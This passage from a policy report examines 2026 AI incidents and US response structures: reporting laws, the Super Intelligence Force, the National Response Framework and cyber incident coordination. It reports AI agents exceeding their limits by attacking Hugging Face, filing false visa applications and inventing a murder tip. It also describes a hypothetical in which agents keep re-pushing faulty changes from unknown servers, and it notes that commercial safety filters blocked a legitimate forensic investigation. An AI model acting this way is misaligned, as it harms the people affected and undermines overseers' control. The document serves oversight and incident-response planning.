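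The visa case is the best documented of those involving the US government. A test model at Anthropic submitted 19 visa applications to the State Department's live website in August 2025 and one more in May 2026, according to a department official quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026, but the official's dates are probably more reliable. The department processed none of the applications, and the model did not hack any of the department's systems.

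Anthropic told officials about the activity on 8 October 2026. The next day the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent repeats. Stan calls this the Force's first case. Its leaders said the process was "not optional", but PJ Media noted that they had not specified a penalty. The Force said Anthropic had told it the activity was over, and the reports don't mention any independent check. Relying on the company's word may be fine for incomplete visa forms, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a serious incident finished.

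Anthropic disclosed a smaller case at about the same time. On 18 July one of its models invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a website. A spam filter caught it before detectives in Philadelphia saw it. The company found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

### How long it took

The table gives the dates as far as public accounts establish them. "Developer found out" is the date the AI company learned that its own system was responsible.

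| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September (Australia) | Unclear |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April 2026 | After 21 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August | Unclear | By September |
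| US government websites | Summer 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September |
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Unclear | 8 October 2026 | By 10 October |
| Philadelphia murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October (city police) | By 10 October |

Where the delay can be measured, most of it came before the developer knew about the incident. The Philadelphia police were notified after 81 days, and Anthropic had known for only nine of them. OpenAI reported the access to the Medicare portal after 84 days, having known about it for between 10 and 40. The delay for the first visa applications was about 14 months, but the public accounts don't show how much of that came after Anthropic found them.

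A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. If a law had required OpenAI to call a federal agency within an hour of learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the call would have come on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. To call earlier, OpenAI would have had to report the internal compromise of 5 July, which at the time seemed confined to its own network.

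Hugging Face detected the attack within days because it was the target and was watching its own systems. The State Department's website accepted 20 false applications, and public accounts don't suggest anyone there noticed before Anthropic called. Better monitoring by potential victims might therefore improve early warning as much as stricter rules for developers, although an incomplete form is much harder to spot than a break-in.

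### Who investigated and contained the incidents

Companies handled nearly all of the response. Hugging Face expelled the agents and rebuilt its compromised machines before it knew whose agents they were. It also hired outside forensic specialists and used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to do that analysis with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to less restricted models only after the two companies were in contact. An agency that could vouch for a victim to every major AI developer might have solved the problem on the first day. None of the tasks that the White House has assigned since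 2025 clearly includes vouching for victims.

OpenAI staff stopped the tests, removed accounts that agents had created and cut the research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July they had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI had missed it despite having full access to its own records. A federal official trying to confirm that the incident was over would have had to rely on OpenAI's report, which was wrong for those six days.

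OpenAI also had trouble deciding who was in charge. The people on call in June treated the agents' behavior as a side effect of a test, and the leaders of incident response did not recognize the importance of the message board in early July. OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It has more control over its staff than any lead agency would have over other agencies, but it still had to work out these roles after the incidents.

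The government could not have switched off OpenAI's agents faster than OpenAI could, and the attack on Hugging Face was over by the time the cause was known, so it would be unfair to say the government simply failed. Leaving containment to developers makes sense as long as they know the system is theirs and want to stop it.

The government's slowness afterwards is harder to excuse. In mid-September, Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington. Michael Garcia, a policy official at CISA until June, told them that people feared "getting ahead of the president" and that technology executives had called Trump to get proposed policies changed or dropped. This is one former official's account, but it would help explain why an agency with the legal authority to do more might wait for instructions.

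The clearest result of the summer's incidents was voluntary guidance on keeping models inside their test environments. CISA and the NSA led its release on 16 October, almost three months after OpenAI's announcement. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. Yet CISA was not on the Super Intelligence Force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' view that the Force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

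The Hugging Face attack also left a practical problem that the Force's planned warning system may not solve. From 13 to 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by AI agents and OpenAI had records of agents misbehaving on its own network, but neither knew the two were connected until they compared credentials. The government could have found the connection sooner by sending Hugging Face's evidence to the few companies able to build such agents and asking each whether the agents were theirs. The FBI had the complaint, but nothing public shows that it asked the companies or that anyone was responsible for doing so.

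## Who must be told about an AI incident and what happens next

As of early December 2026, no federal law written for AI appears to require a company to tell the federal government that it has lost control of a model or that someone has stolen one. California requires companies to report the worst incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In both states the reports go to a state office, which does not appear to have a duty to pass them on to the federal government. The Super Intelligence Force has demanded prompt notification and is designing a federal reporting system, but it has issued nothing binding.

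### From the engineer to a government desk

A monitoring program or an on-call engineer usually raises the first alarm, and it may go no further, as happened at OpenAI in June. If staff think an incident is serious, they refer it to the company's security managers and lawyers, who work out which laws apply and whom to call.

NIST, NSA and CISA's voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is the closest thing to federal instructions for that call. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if the agent harms nobody outside the company. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

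These definitions matter because ordinary cyber reporting starts from the victim, whose system someone has broken into. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, and there may be no break-in. The agencies' examples are an agent moving physical machinery or making payments without permission. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic's visa applications fit the new definition although nobody hacked anything.

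National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* puts legal reporting duties first, including cyber reports to CISA and law enforcement, followed by a voluntary report to CAISI and the NSA. A careful company in California could therefore contact the FBI, CISA, CAISI, the NSA and a state office about the same agent. The practices don't appear to make any of these offices responsible for the case.

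### The channels

The table shows the main channels. The two state laws are the only ones written for AI incidents that carry a penalty.

| Channel | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | Must the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" (defined below) | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Must review developers' reports and publish a yearly summary; may forward reports to Washington |
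| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | No known duty to respond or tell Washington |
| CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, once its rule takes effect | Serious cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organization, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Subpoena, then a possible civil suit | Must share reports with other federal agencies within 24 hours |
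| Voluntary arrangements with CAISI | Whatever the company chooses to share | CAISI, and the NSA under the October practices | None | None | No |
| Ordinary report to the FBI or CISA | Suspected crime or intrusion | FBI or CISA | Usually none | Usually none | No; each decides how to help |

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
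- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves the term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The New York law includes the last three in almost the same words, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

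Under SB 53, a company that discovered a spy had copied its best model would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behavior met the test for deception, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it didn't. Other rules, such as those for defense contractors, might apply in particular cases, but they depend on who the company's customers are and have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

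The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting deadlines don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline to finalize it. In May 2026 the security vendor Tech Jacks Solutions still described the 72-hour and 24-hour limits as proposed, and it is unclear whether CISA has finalized the rule since. Even under a final rule, the duty to report would fall on the organization that suffers the incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital might have to report it, but the agent's developer might not.

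An ordinary report to the FBI or CISA has the advantage of leading to a familiar process. CISA's draft update of the national plan for cyber incidents (2024) divides the work into four parts: helping the victim protect its systems, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence, and the victim's own response.

CAISI knows the models best, but companies deal with it voluntarily, and it is weaker than its place in the October practices would suggest. The center, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the center's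 findings. The arrangement might help in an emergency, since a warning that reached CAISI could get to the White House within the hour, but companies can't rely much on an informal arrangement.

### A report is not yet a response

The first official notice of a national emergency could arrive at a state office in California. SB 53 allows that office, or the state's attorney general, to send reports to the federal government, but doesn't require it. Officials who pass reports on must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. In an emergency, these cautions, though sensible for routine filings, would give officials reasons to wait for legal advice, and the law sets no deadline for their decision.

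California's Office of Emergency Services manages emergencies, mostly fires, floods and earthquakes, and has working links to FEMA. An experienced duty officer there would probably call FEMA whether or not the statute required it. New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services is stranger, because that department supervises banks and insurers. It already collects cyber incident reports from them, but it has no operations center for disasters.

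In the most urgent cases, the California office may not be the first to learn of an incident. The 24-hour notice goes to a law enforcement or public safety agency appropriate to the incident, and the developer chooses which one. If the developer calls the FBI, the federal government knows at once, whereas a report to local police, like the one Anthropic made over the false murder tip, reaches it less directly.

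Neither state requires much detail in the report. New York's report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. A company could write that in twenty minutes, which is an advantage, but an official reading it might not learn whether the agent was still running or who else it had attacked.

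Outsiders can't easily check how well the California system works. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets from the copies that legislators and the governor see, CalMatters (2025) reported. The office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

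According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's office will be able to accept a federal law or federal guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. California's law has a similar provision. If the federal government wrote an equivalent standard, companies might satisfy the states by reporting directly to Washington. States would then not need to forward the reports or pass new legislation. For now, the administration has instead left the binding duties to the states while assigning Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

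### What the Super Intelligence Force has asked for

After warning in October about late notification, the Force planned a reporting system, which Emil Michael is to build. As Stan describes it, the system should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). It would cover more than the October practices, which leave out cases where an attacker steers the model.

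Scott Kupor said in a CNBC interview on 12 October that developers must notify the government when problems arise. MeriTalk reported that he also said the Force would not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves, and suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check. He was vaguer about losing control of a model. He expected safeguards to evolve with the technology and said there was no "magical kill switch" for slowing AI down, since rivals would carry on. His reported remarks don't include a contingency plan for what happens if a company says its safeguards have failed.

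According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Jay Clayton said on 17 October that a central priority was to settle how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond, and the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

By the Force's 12 November meeting, the emphasis had shifted from threats to incentives. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and members discussed how critical infrastructure operators could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

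Accounts differ on who would get the liability relief. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses AI-driven attackers have overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, describes the task force urging agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies will report serious incidents. Sparing a hacked water utility seems fair and might bring in reports that nobody would otherwise see, but sparing the developer of the agent that did the hacking would remove most of the force of October's warning.

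None of this has led to binding rules. As Stan (2026) noted at the outset in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the Force has no authority from Congress, so it can urge regulators to be lenient but cannot order companies to report. CNA's account of the milestones that companies accepted on 3 December mentions no duty to notify anyone. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gives companies legal protection when they monitor for threats and share what they find, was due to expire in December.

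### A proposed early-warning system

A warning could also come before any incident, when a developer's own tests first show that a model can do something dangerous. Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that Congress build a system for those cases. The memo illustrates it with a model that turns out to be good at hacking:

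1. During development, a company finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems without help.
2. The company reports this to a coordinating office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The report covers the tests, the safeguards and the computing power used in training.
3. The office assesses the report and sends it to the agency that leads on that type of threat, in this case CISA.
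4. CISA checks the claim and confirms that the model can find certain flaws in some older systems.
5. CISA signs a priority contract with the developer and infrastructure operators, who use the model to find the flaws and patch them before attackers can.

Under the proposal, Congress would assign a lead agency for each of six risks: chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, cyber, manipulation, and loss of control. CAISI's predecessor would have been the interim lead for anything else. If hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk, the president and the National Security Council would take over coordination. The proposal's main strength is that every report would reach somebody whose job was to act on it.

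Parts of the memo are out of date. It relies on the Bureau of Industry and Security because a 2023 order by President Biden already required companies to send the bureau test results, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The memo's hacking example came close to happening in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws now covers roughly the last three steps, for one kind of threat.

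### Would a duty to report backfire?

Companies might write less honest reports if they had to hand them over because, as Hoefer argues, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. National Law Review's article on the October practices already advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep them legally privileged.

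Congress has already protected companies that report cyberattacks. Under CIRCIA, regulators can't punish a company on the basis of its report, and plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence, though they can still obtain the underlying facts by other means. The Federation of American Scientists wants similar protections for AI incident reports, including an exemption from freedom of information requests. Congress would have to decide whether an AI developer deserves the same protection as the victim of a cyberattack. Without a duty to report, companies have not been especially forthcoming, as this year's late disclosures showed.

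The other worry is that the government would receive more reports than it could handle. In 2024 CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, and the agency has shrunk since. A reporting duty limited to the most advanced AI models would be far easier to manage. The Federation of American Scientists expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimated that processing them would cost $8 million, nearly CAISI's entire budget.

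That estimate is for dangerous capabilities, and near-misses could be much more common. Officials would need a way to separate the urgent ones from the rest. NIST, the NSA and CISA advise companies to score the severity of their incidents, but list severity scores as a subject for future work. Until the agencies agree on a scale, each company will decide for itself which incidents are urgent enough to report immediately.

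## Whether an AI incident fits the National Response Framework

An official in Washington who received a report of an AI incident would probably turn first to the National Response Framework, the federal guide to how the country responds to disasters and emergencies. Officials could use it to organize a good deal of help for the people affected, but it appears to make no one responsible for finding out that an AI system is the cause or for getting that system stopped.

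### The Homeland Security Secretary's role

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress and President George W. Bush set out to merge many federal emergency plans into one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework*. Bush laid down the basic rules in the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), or Directive 5 for short. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the "principal Federal official for domestic incident management". The Secretary coordinates the federal response to terrorist attacks, major disasters and "other emergencies" if any one of these conditions applies:

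- Another federal agency asks the Secretary for help.
- State and local authorities cannot cope and ask for federal help.
- More than one federal agency has become substantially involved.
- The president tells the Secretary to take over.

Almost any serious AI incident would involve several agencies, so the Secretary would not have to wait for a call from a governor or the president. That makes the Secretary the closest thing the United States has to a default leader in a domestic AI emergency. The directive also makes the Secretary responsible for informing the public, which no AI directive since 2025 seems to have assigned to anyone.

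The Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates other departments but does not command them. Directive 5 leaves every agency's legal powers unchanged. The attorney general leads criminal investigations of terrorism, the defense secretary keeps command of the military, and the secretary of state handles international matters. White House advisers coordinate policy, but the directive gives them no authority to issue orders. So in a dispute between CISA and the FBI, the Secretary could overrule CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, but would have to persuade the FBI or go to the president.

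### How the Framework works

Directive 5 also required a single "all-hazards" plan, meaning one response structure for every kind of disaster, with annexes for special cases. The reasoning is that people need shelter, medical care and information whether a flood or a bomb has driven them from their homes. The plan had to be unclassified, but Bush allowed classified annexes, so it could include a secret annex on AI.

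The first plan worked badly during Hurricane Katrina, and the Framework replaced it in 2008. The current version is the fourth edition, FEMA's *National Response Framework* (2019), which FEMA said drew on lessons from the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry, *National Response Framework*, still describes that edition, and FEMA does not appear to have published a successor.

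FEMA's *Course Overview*, part of its online training, explains that officials can use any part of the Framework at any time. The response starts with local fire services, hospitals and police. If they need more help, the state helps first, then neighboring states, then the federal government.

Federal help comes through 15 emergency support functions, groups of agencies that each supply one kind of help. FEMA explains in another course that the agency with the most relevant expertise or authority leads each group. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services coordinates public health and medical services, and FEMA coordinates shelter and other emergency assistance, according to FEMA's *Emergency Support Functions*. FEMA's coordination center in Washington activates a function by issuing an order, and the agency then sends people. FEMA's *Emergency Support Function Annexes* (2008)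 describes this procedure for an earlier edition of the framework, but the basic method is still in use.

The 2019 edition of the Framework added a function for businesses and infrastructure that the other functions don't cover. CISA coordinates it, and it is meant for failures that spread from one industry to another. It is probably the part of the Framework best suited to an AI incident.

FEMA also introduced "community lifelines" in that edition, meaning the services a community cannot do without, such as health care, energy and communications. Responders track which lifelines have broken down and use FEMA's estimates of the immediate and possible effects to decide what to restore first.

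Some kinds of emergency have their own documents. Under the plan that preceded the Framework, each incident annex named a coordinating agency for one kind of emergency, such as a cyberattack, while DHS kept overall responsibility. Today the annexes are part of federal operational plans, which describe in more detail how agencies work together. Oil and chemical spills have a separate national plan, under which the Environmental Protection Agency or the Coast Guard leads.

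The Homeland Security Secretary therefore does not lead every response. Another agency can lead under its own legal powers, as the Forest Service does in many wildfires, or because the president chooses it. The lead agency can borrow teams and facilities from Homeland Security without giving up the lead. Another agency could also lead the response to an AI emergency if it had the legal powers or the president chose it.

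### Whether AI appears in the plans

Directive 5 doesn't mention AI. FEMA's course defines an incident as an emergency or disaster from any type of threat or hazard, "ranging from accidents and natural disasters to cyber intrusions and terrorist attacks". That definition is broad enough to cover AI incidents. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's network would count as a cyber intrusion, and an agent damaging the network by mistake would count as an accident.

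The published incident annexes cover biological, nuclear, and oil and chemical incidents, as well as long power outages. None appears to treat AI as a hazard or as a cause. The power outage annex is a precedent because it covers the loss of a service, whatever the cause. An annex on the loss of digital services could work the same way, but FEMA doesn't seem to have written one.

Federal risk assessments have begun to include AI. Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which predates today's AI, sorted threats into natural hazards, accidents and deliberate attacks, including cyberattacks. In 2022 Congress ordered a new assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the research organization RAND published for Homeland Security in October 2024. It covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

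The 2022 law also required Homeland Security to add a strategy for catastrophes to the federal operational plans. The strategy must cover people's basic needs and coordination with states and local governments. It is unclear whether the department has finished it. Even a good strategy would mostly help people live through a catastrophe, and the law does not require the strategy to name anyone to stop an AI system causing one.

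### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has reviewed both the plans and FEMA itself. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of national preparedness policy, partly to move away from the all-hazards approach. He also called for a National Risk Register and proposals to simplify the overlapping lists of functions and lifelines. The White House does not appear to have published a register or a replacement for the Framework.

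The register could matter for AI because agencies tend to plan for the risks on an official list. Trump's order called for it to cover "natural and malign" risks to infrastructure. An AI agent accidentally shutting down a payment network would be neither, so that risk might be left out unless the officials compiling the register interpreted the order broadly.

The review of FEMA has been more public. Trump set up a FEMA Review Council in January 2025. In December, a draft of its report proposed halving FEMA's workforce, according to CNN's *Trump’s FEMA council to recommend dramatic downsizing and overhaul* (2025). The final report, which the Council approved on 7 May 2026, proposed raising the damage threshold for federal disaster aid by more than half. The Council found that 29 percent of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen short of the higher threshold, according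 to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026).

Many of the changes proposed by the FEMA Review Council need Congress to act (CBS News, 2026, *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*). The Congressional Research Service wrote in June that the outcome was still uncertain. In September a federal judge ruled that the plan to cut FEMA's workforce by half was unlawful (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). David Richardson, who ran FEMA for part of 2025 and tried to shrink it drastically, said the administration had given up on abolishing it (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). By then the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, according to Brown (2026, *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*).

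The administration still wants states to do more. On 20 October FEMA's head told state officials that they must be able to handle most disasters without federal help, according to Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026), which quotes a Politico report. In November Richardson described a leaked FEMA memo that called for winding down routine disaster aid within six months. In the opinion piece *Last Chance*, Richardson (2026) approved of the aim but predicted that the plan would fail.

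Most of these proposals concern money for rebuilding, which an AI emergency might not require if, for example, it caused an outage but damaged no roads or houses. It would matter more whether FEMA still had enough experienced staff to run its coordination center and send teams to the states. FEMA often does that work without a presidential disaster declaration. It deployed 11 times for such incidents in 2022 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026).

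The Council complained that Congress and presidents had given FEMA too many missions. Anyone who wanted to add AI emergencies to those missions would have to argue against that view.

### An invented outage in three states

Suppose a contractor uses AI agents to maintain software for hospitals, banks and shops in Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky. The agents run on a frontier model from a company in California. On a Monday morning, they start pushing a faulty change to the systems of the contractor's customers. Card payments fail, and hospitals lose access to patient records. Technicians undo the change in some places, but the agents make it again within an hour. Some of the agents are running on cloud servers that the contractor doesn't know about.

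At first nobody knows that AI agents are involved. Card payments fail. Hospital screens go blank, so staff switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. The three governors open their emergency centers and ask other states for nurses and equipment, but the nearest states may keep theirs in case the outage spreads.

By Monday afternoon the health department is talking to hospitals, the Treasury to banks and CISA to software companies. More than one agency is substantially involved, so under Directive 5 the Homeland Security Secretary coordinates the federal response. FEMA can have teams in the state emergency centers within 12 hours of sending them. These are the support functions that it would probably activate or put on standby:

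| Support function | Coordinator | Likely work |
|---|---|---|
| Information and planning | FEMA | Collects reports from the three states and plans the federal response |
| Public health and medical services | Health department | Helps to move patients and sends staff and supplies |
| Cross-sector business and infrastructure | CISA | Works with banks, payment companies and software suppliers to restore service |
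| Logistics | General Services Administration and FEMA | Finds and ships equipment, such as replacement computers |
| Mass care | FEMA | Gets food and other essentials to people who cannot pay |
| Communications | CISA | Helps if the faults reach phone networks or emergency call centers |
| Public safety and security | Justice Department | Supports local police if shops or banks need protection |
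| External affairs | Homeland Security | Coordinates what the government tells the public |

Most of the framework would be useful in an AI emergency. It is weakest on payments, because none of its support functions is devoted to finance. FEMA counts banking and card payments as part of the communications lifeline, and CISA would deal with the companies through its cross-sector function. The Treasury, which knows the banks best, would have to work through or around that arrangement, though the agencies could probably sort this out quickly.

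By Tuesday, every agency in the table could be doing its job well while the agents went on causing new outages.

Someone would first have to decide whether an AI model was the cause. The agents use the contractor's own passwords, so the changes look like a bad software update. CISA can send technical staff to a hospital that asks for help, the FBI can investigate if it suspects a crime, and CAISI's testers might recognize the behavior of a particular model. The health department would hear from hospitals and the Treasury from banks, and someone would have to notice that all the victims used the same contractor. FEMA's planners would have the reports in one place, but they are not trained to read computer logs. None of these agencies has the job of announcing a conclusion that the others must accept.

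Someone would then have to find the agents and shut them down, and no support function includes that work. The contractor could stop the ones it knew about. The developer in California could cut off access to its model, and cloud companies could close the accounts that the other agents were using. CISA's cross-sector staff would be the most likely to call all three, since they already deal with businesses, but they might only be able to request these steps. If the contractor were running an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer could not cut off access.

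Other AI developers would also need a warning, because their agents might have the same flaw or their records might show problems at the same contractor's customers. CISA often sends alerts to infrastructure operators, and the external affairs staff would speak to the public, but AI developers don't clearly belong to either audience. CAISI has contacts at these companies but coordinates none of the support functions.

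FEMA's way of measuring progress could also mislead people. Responders judge the lifelines by whether services are working, so a hospital that had recovered its records would look stable even if an AI agent on a forgotten server was about to delete them again. Officials would need to know that every agent had stopped before declaring the emergency over, and a status report on hospitals wouldn't include that information.

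### Whether the Framework is enough

The Framework arguably already covers AI incidents without a special plan. A hospital that loses its records needs the same nurses and paper forms whether a hacker, a storm or an AI agent caused the loss. Responders can start work before anyone knows the cause, which helps when finding it might take days. A separate AI plan might slow them down, because officials would first have to argue about whether it applied.

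Past federal emergencies give this reading some support. In 1980 the Carter administration used FEMA to set up a processing center for refugees arriving by boat from Cuba, though this was not a natural disaster. FEMA also coordinated much of the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had no single location. But it took over from the health department in March 2020, when the emergency was already under way, and a plan should make that kind of handover unnecessary.

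The opposite reading is that the Framework is for managing the consequences of a disaster in a particular place. Hurricanes and earthquakes end on their own, so responders can concentrate on the damage. FEMA's course says that responsibility generally begins at the local level for incidents with "recognizable geographic boundaries". If an AI system is causing harm from a cloud server abroad, mayors and governors have no power over it, so the usual route from city to state to Washington would start with officials who cannot stop the cause.

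An outage is easier to respond to once its source has stopped. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Repairs took days, but everyone knew whose fault it was, and no new faulty updates were going out. In the invented outage, the agents are still working, and the contractor doesn't know where all of them are.

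Directive 5 makes the second reading less clear-cut. Before 2003, federal policy on terrorism separated "crisis management", such as catching the attackers, from "consequence management", such as treating the injured. In the directive, Bush ordered agencies to treat the two as a single function, so the Homeland Security Secretary could fairly claim that stopping the AI agents was part of the job. But the directive assigns the pursuit of those responsible for terrorism to the attorney general, and it doesn't assign anyone to deal with a machine that is doing damage by mistake.

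The government has a fuller arrangement for oil spills. When the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP owned the well and had much of the equipment and expertise needed to close it. The Coast Guard led the federal response and had the legal authority to direct BP's work. An AI developer whose system was out of control would be in a similar position to BP, except that the system's location might not be known. The Coast Guard's authority came from oil pollution law and a plan written for spills, and the Framework alone would not have supplied it.

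The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, though it overstates the gap. In an AI emergency, the existing support functions could deal with the damage, including moving patients and feeding people. Somebody would also need to work on the source at the same time and be in touch with FEMA's coordination center from the beginning.

The theft of a model's weights would fit the Framework least. It would not close hospitals or lead governors to ask for help, so the support functions would have almost nothing to do. The Homeland Security Secretary might still have grounds to coordinate the response if several agencies became involved, but the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have most of the information and little reason to hand over the case.

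## What the federal cyber incident plan covers

Of all the existing US government plans, the one for large cyberattacks comes closest to fitting an AI emergency. Three agencies lead different parts of the response, and a temporary group coordinates them. The plan would apply if an AI agent broke into a company's network, even if no person had ordered the attack. But it puts nobody in overall command, and it would help little if an AI system caused harm without disturbing anyone's computers.

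### Three leads and the victim

The arrangement dates from July 2016, when President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41, the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). For serious incidents, it has three leads:

- Threat response: The Justice Department leads, through the FBI. Investigators collect evidence, work out who is responsible, look for related incidents and other victims, and try to disrupt the attacker.
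- Asset response: The Department of Homeland Security leads, now through CISA. Its staff help the victim protect its systems and look for other organizations with the same weakness.
- Intelligence support: The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads. Its analysts combine what the agencies know about the threat and identify what they still need to find out.

The victim handles the rest of the response, such as keeping its business running and dealing with customers and lawyers. A federal agency leads this work when it is the victim, but the government usually leaves it to the company when the victim is private.

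Obama gave the FBI its role because serious incidents often raise the possibility that a foreign government is involved. Sensitive networks are an exception. The defense secretary manages both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's networks, and the Director of National Intelligence does so on the intelligence agencies' networks.

CISA's ability to carry out its role has been in doubt since it lost about a third of its staff, roughly one thousand people. In November 2026 the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to add over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Together, these hires would replace more than half of those lost, though new staff need time to learn the work.

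### The coordination group

A "significant" cyber incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The three leads coordinate their response to these incidents through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior White House officials can order one, or two of the agencies that normally take part in cyber policy can request one. The government must form one if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

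The group also includes the agency responsible for the affected industry, such as the Treasury for banks, and can invite companies to take part. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment, so the group has no commander. If the FBI and CISA disagreed over when to take a server offline, they would try to settle it within the group. If they couldn't, it would go to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials, and from there to the president's top national security advisers.

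Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), when a cyber incident also has physical effects, the coordination group joins the group managing those effects. In the hypothetical three-state outage, this would bring the FBI and CISA together with FEMA's planners. This would improve on the National Response Framework alone, because the people working on the cause would be in the same group as those looking after patients.

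The weak point is the White House committee, whose chair was supposed to be the president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor. The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018 (Frazier 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*). Congress created the National Cyber Director in 2021 to fill the gap but gave the office few powers of its own, so its influence depends heavily on the president's trust.

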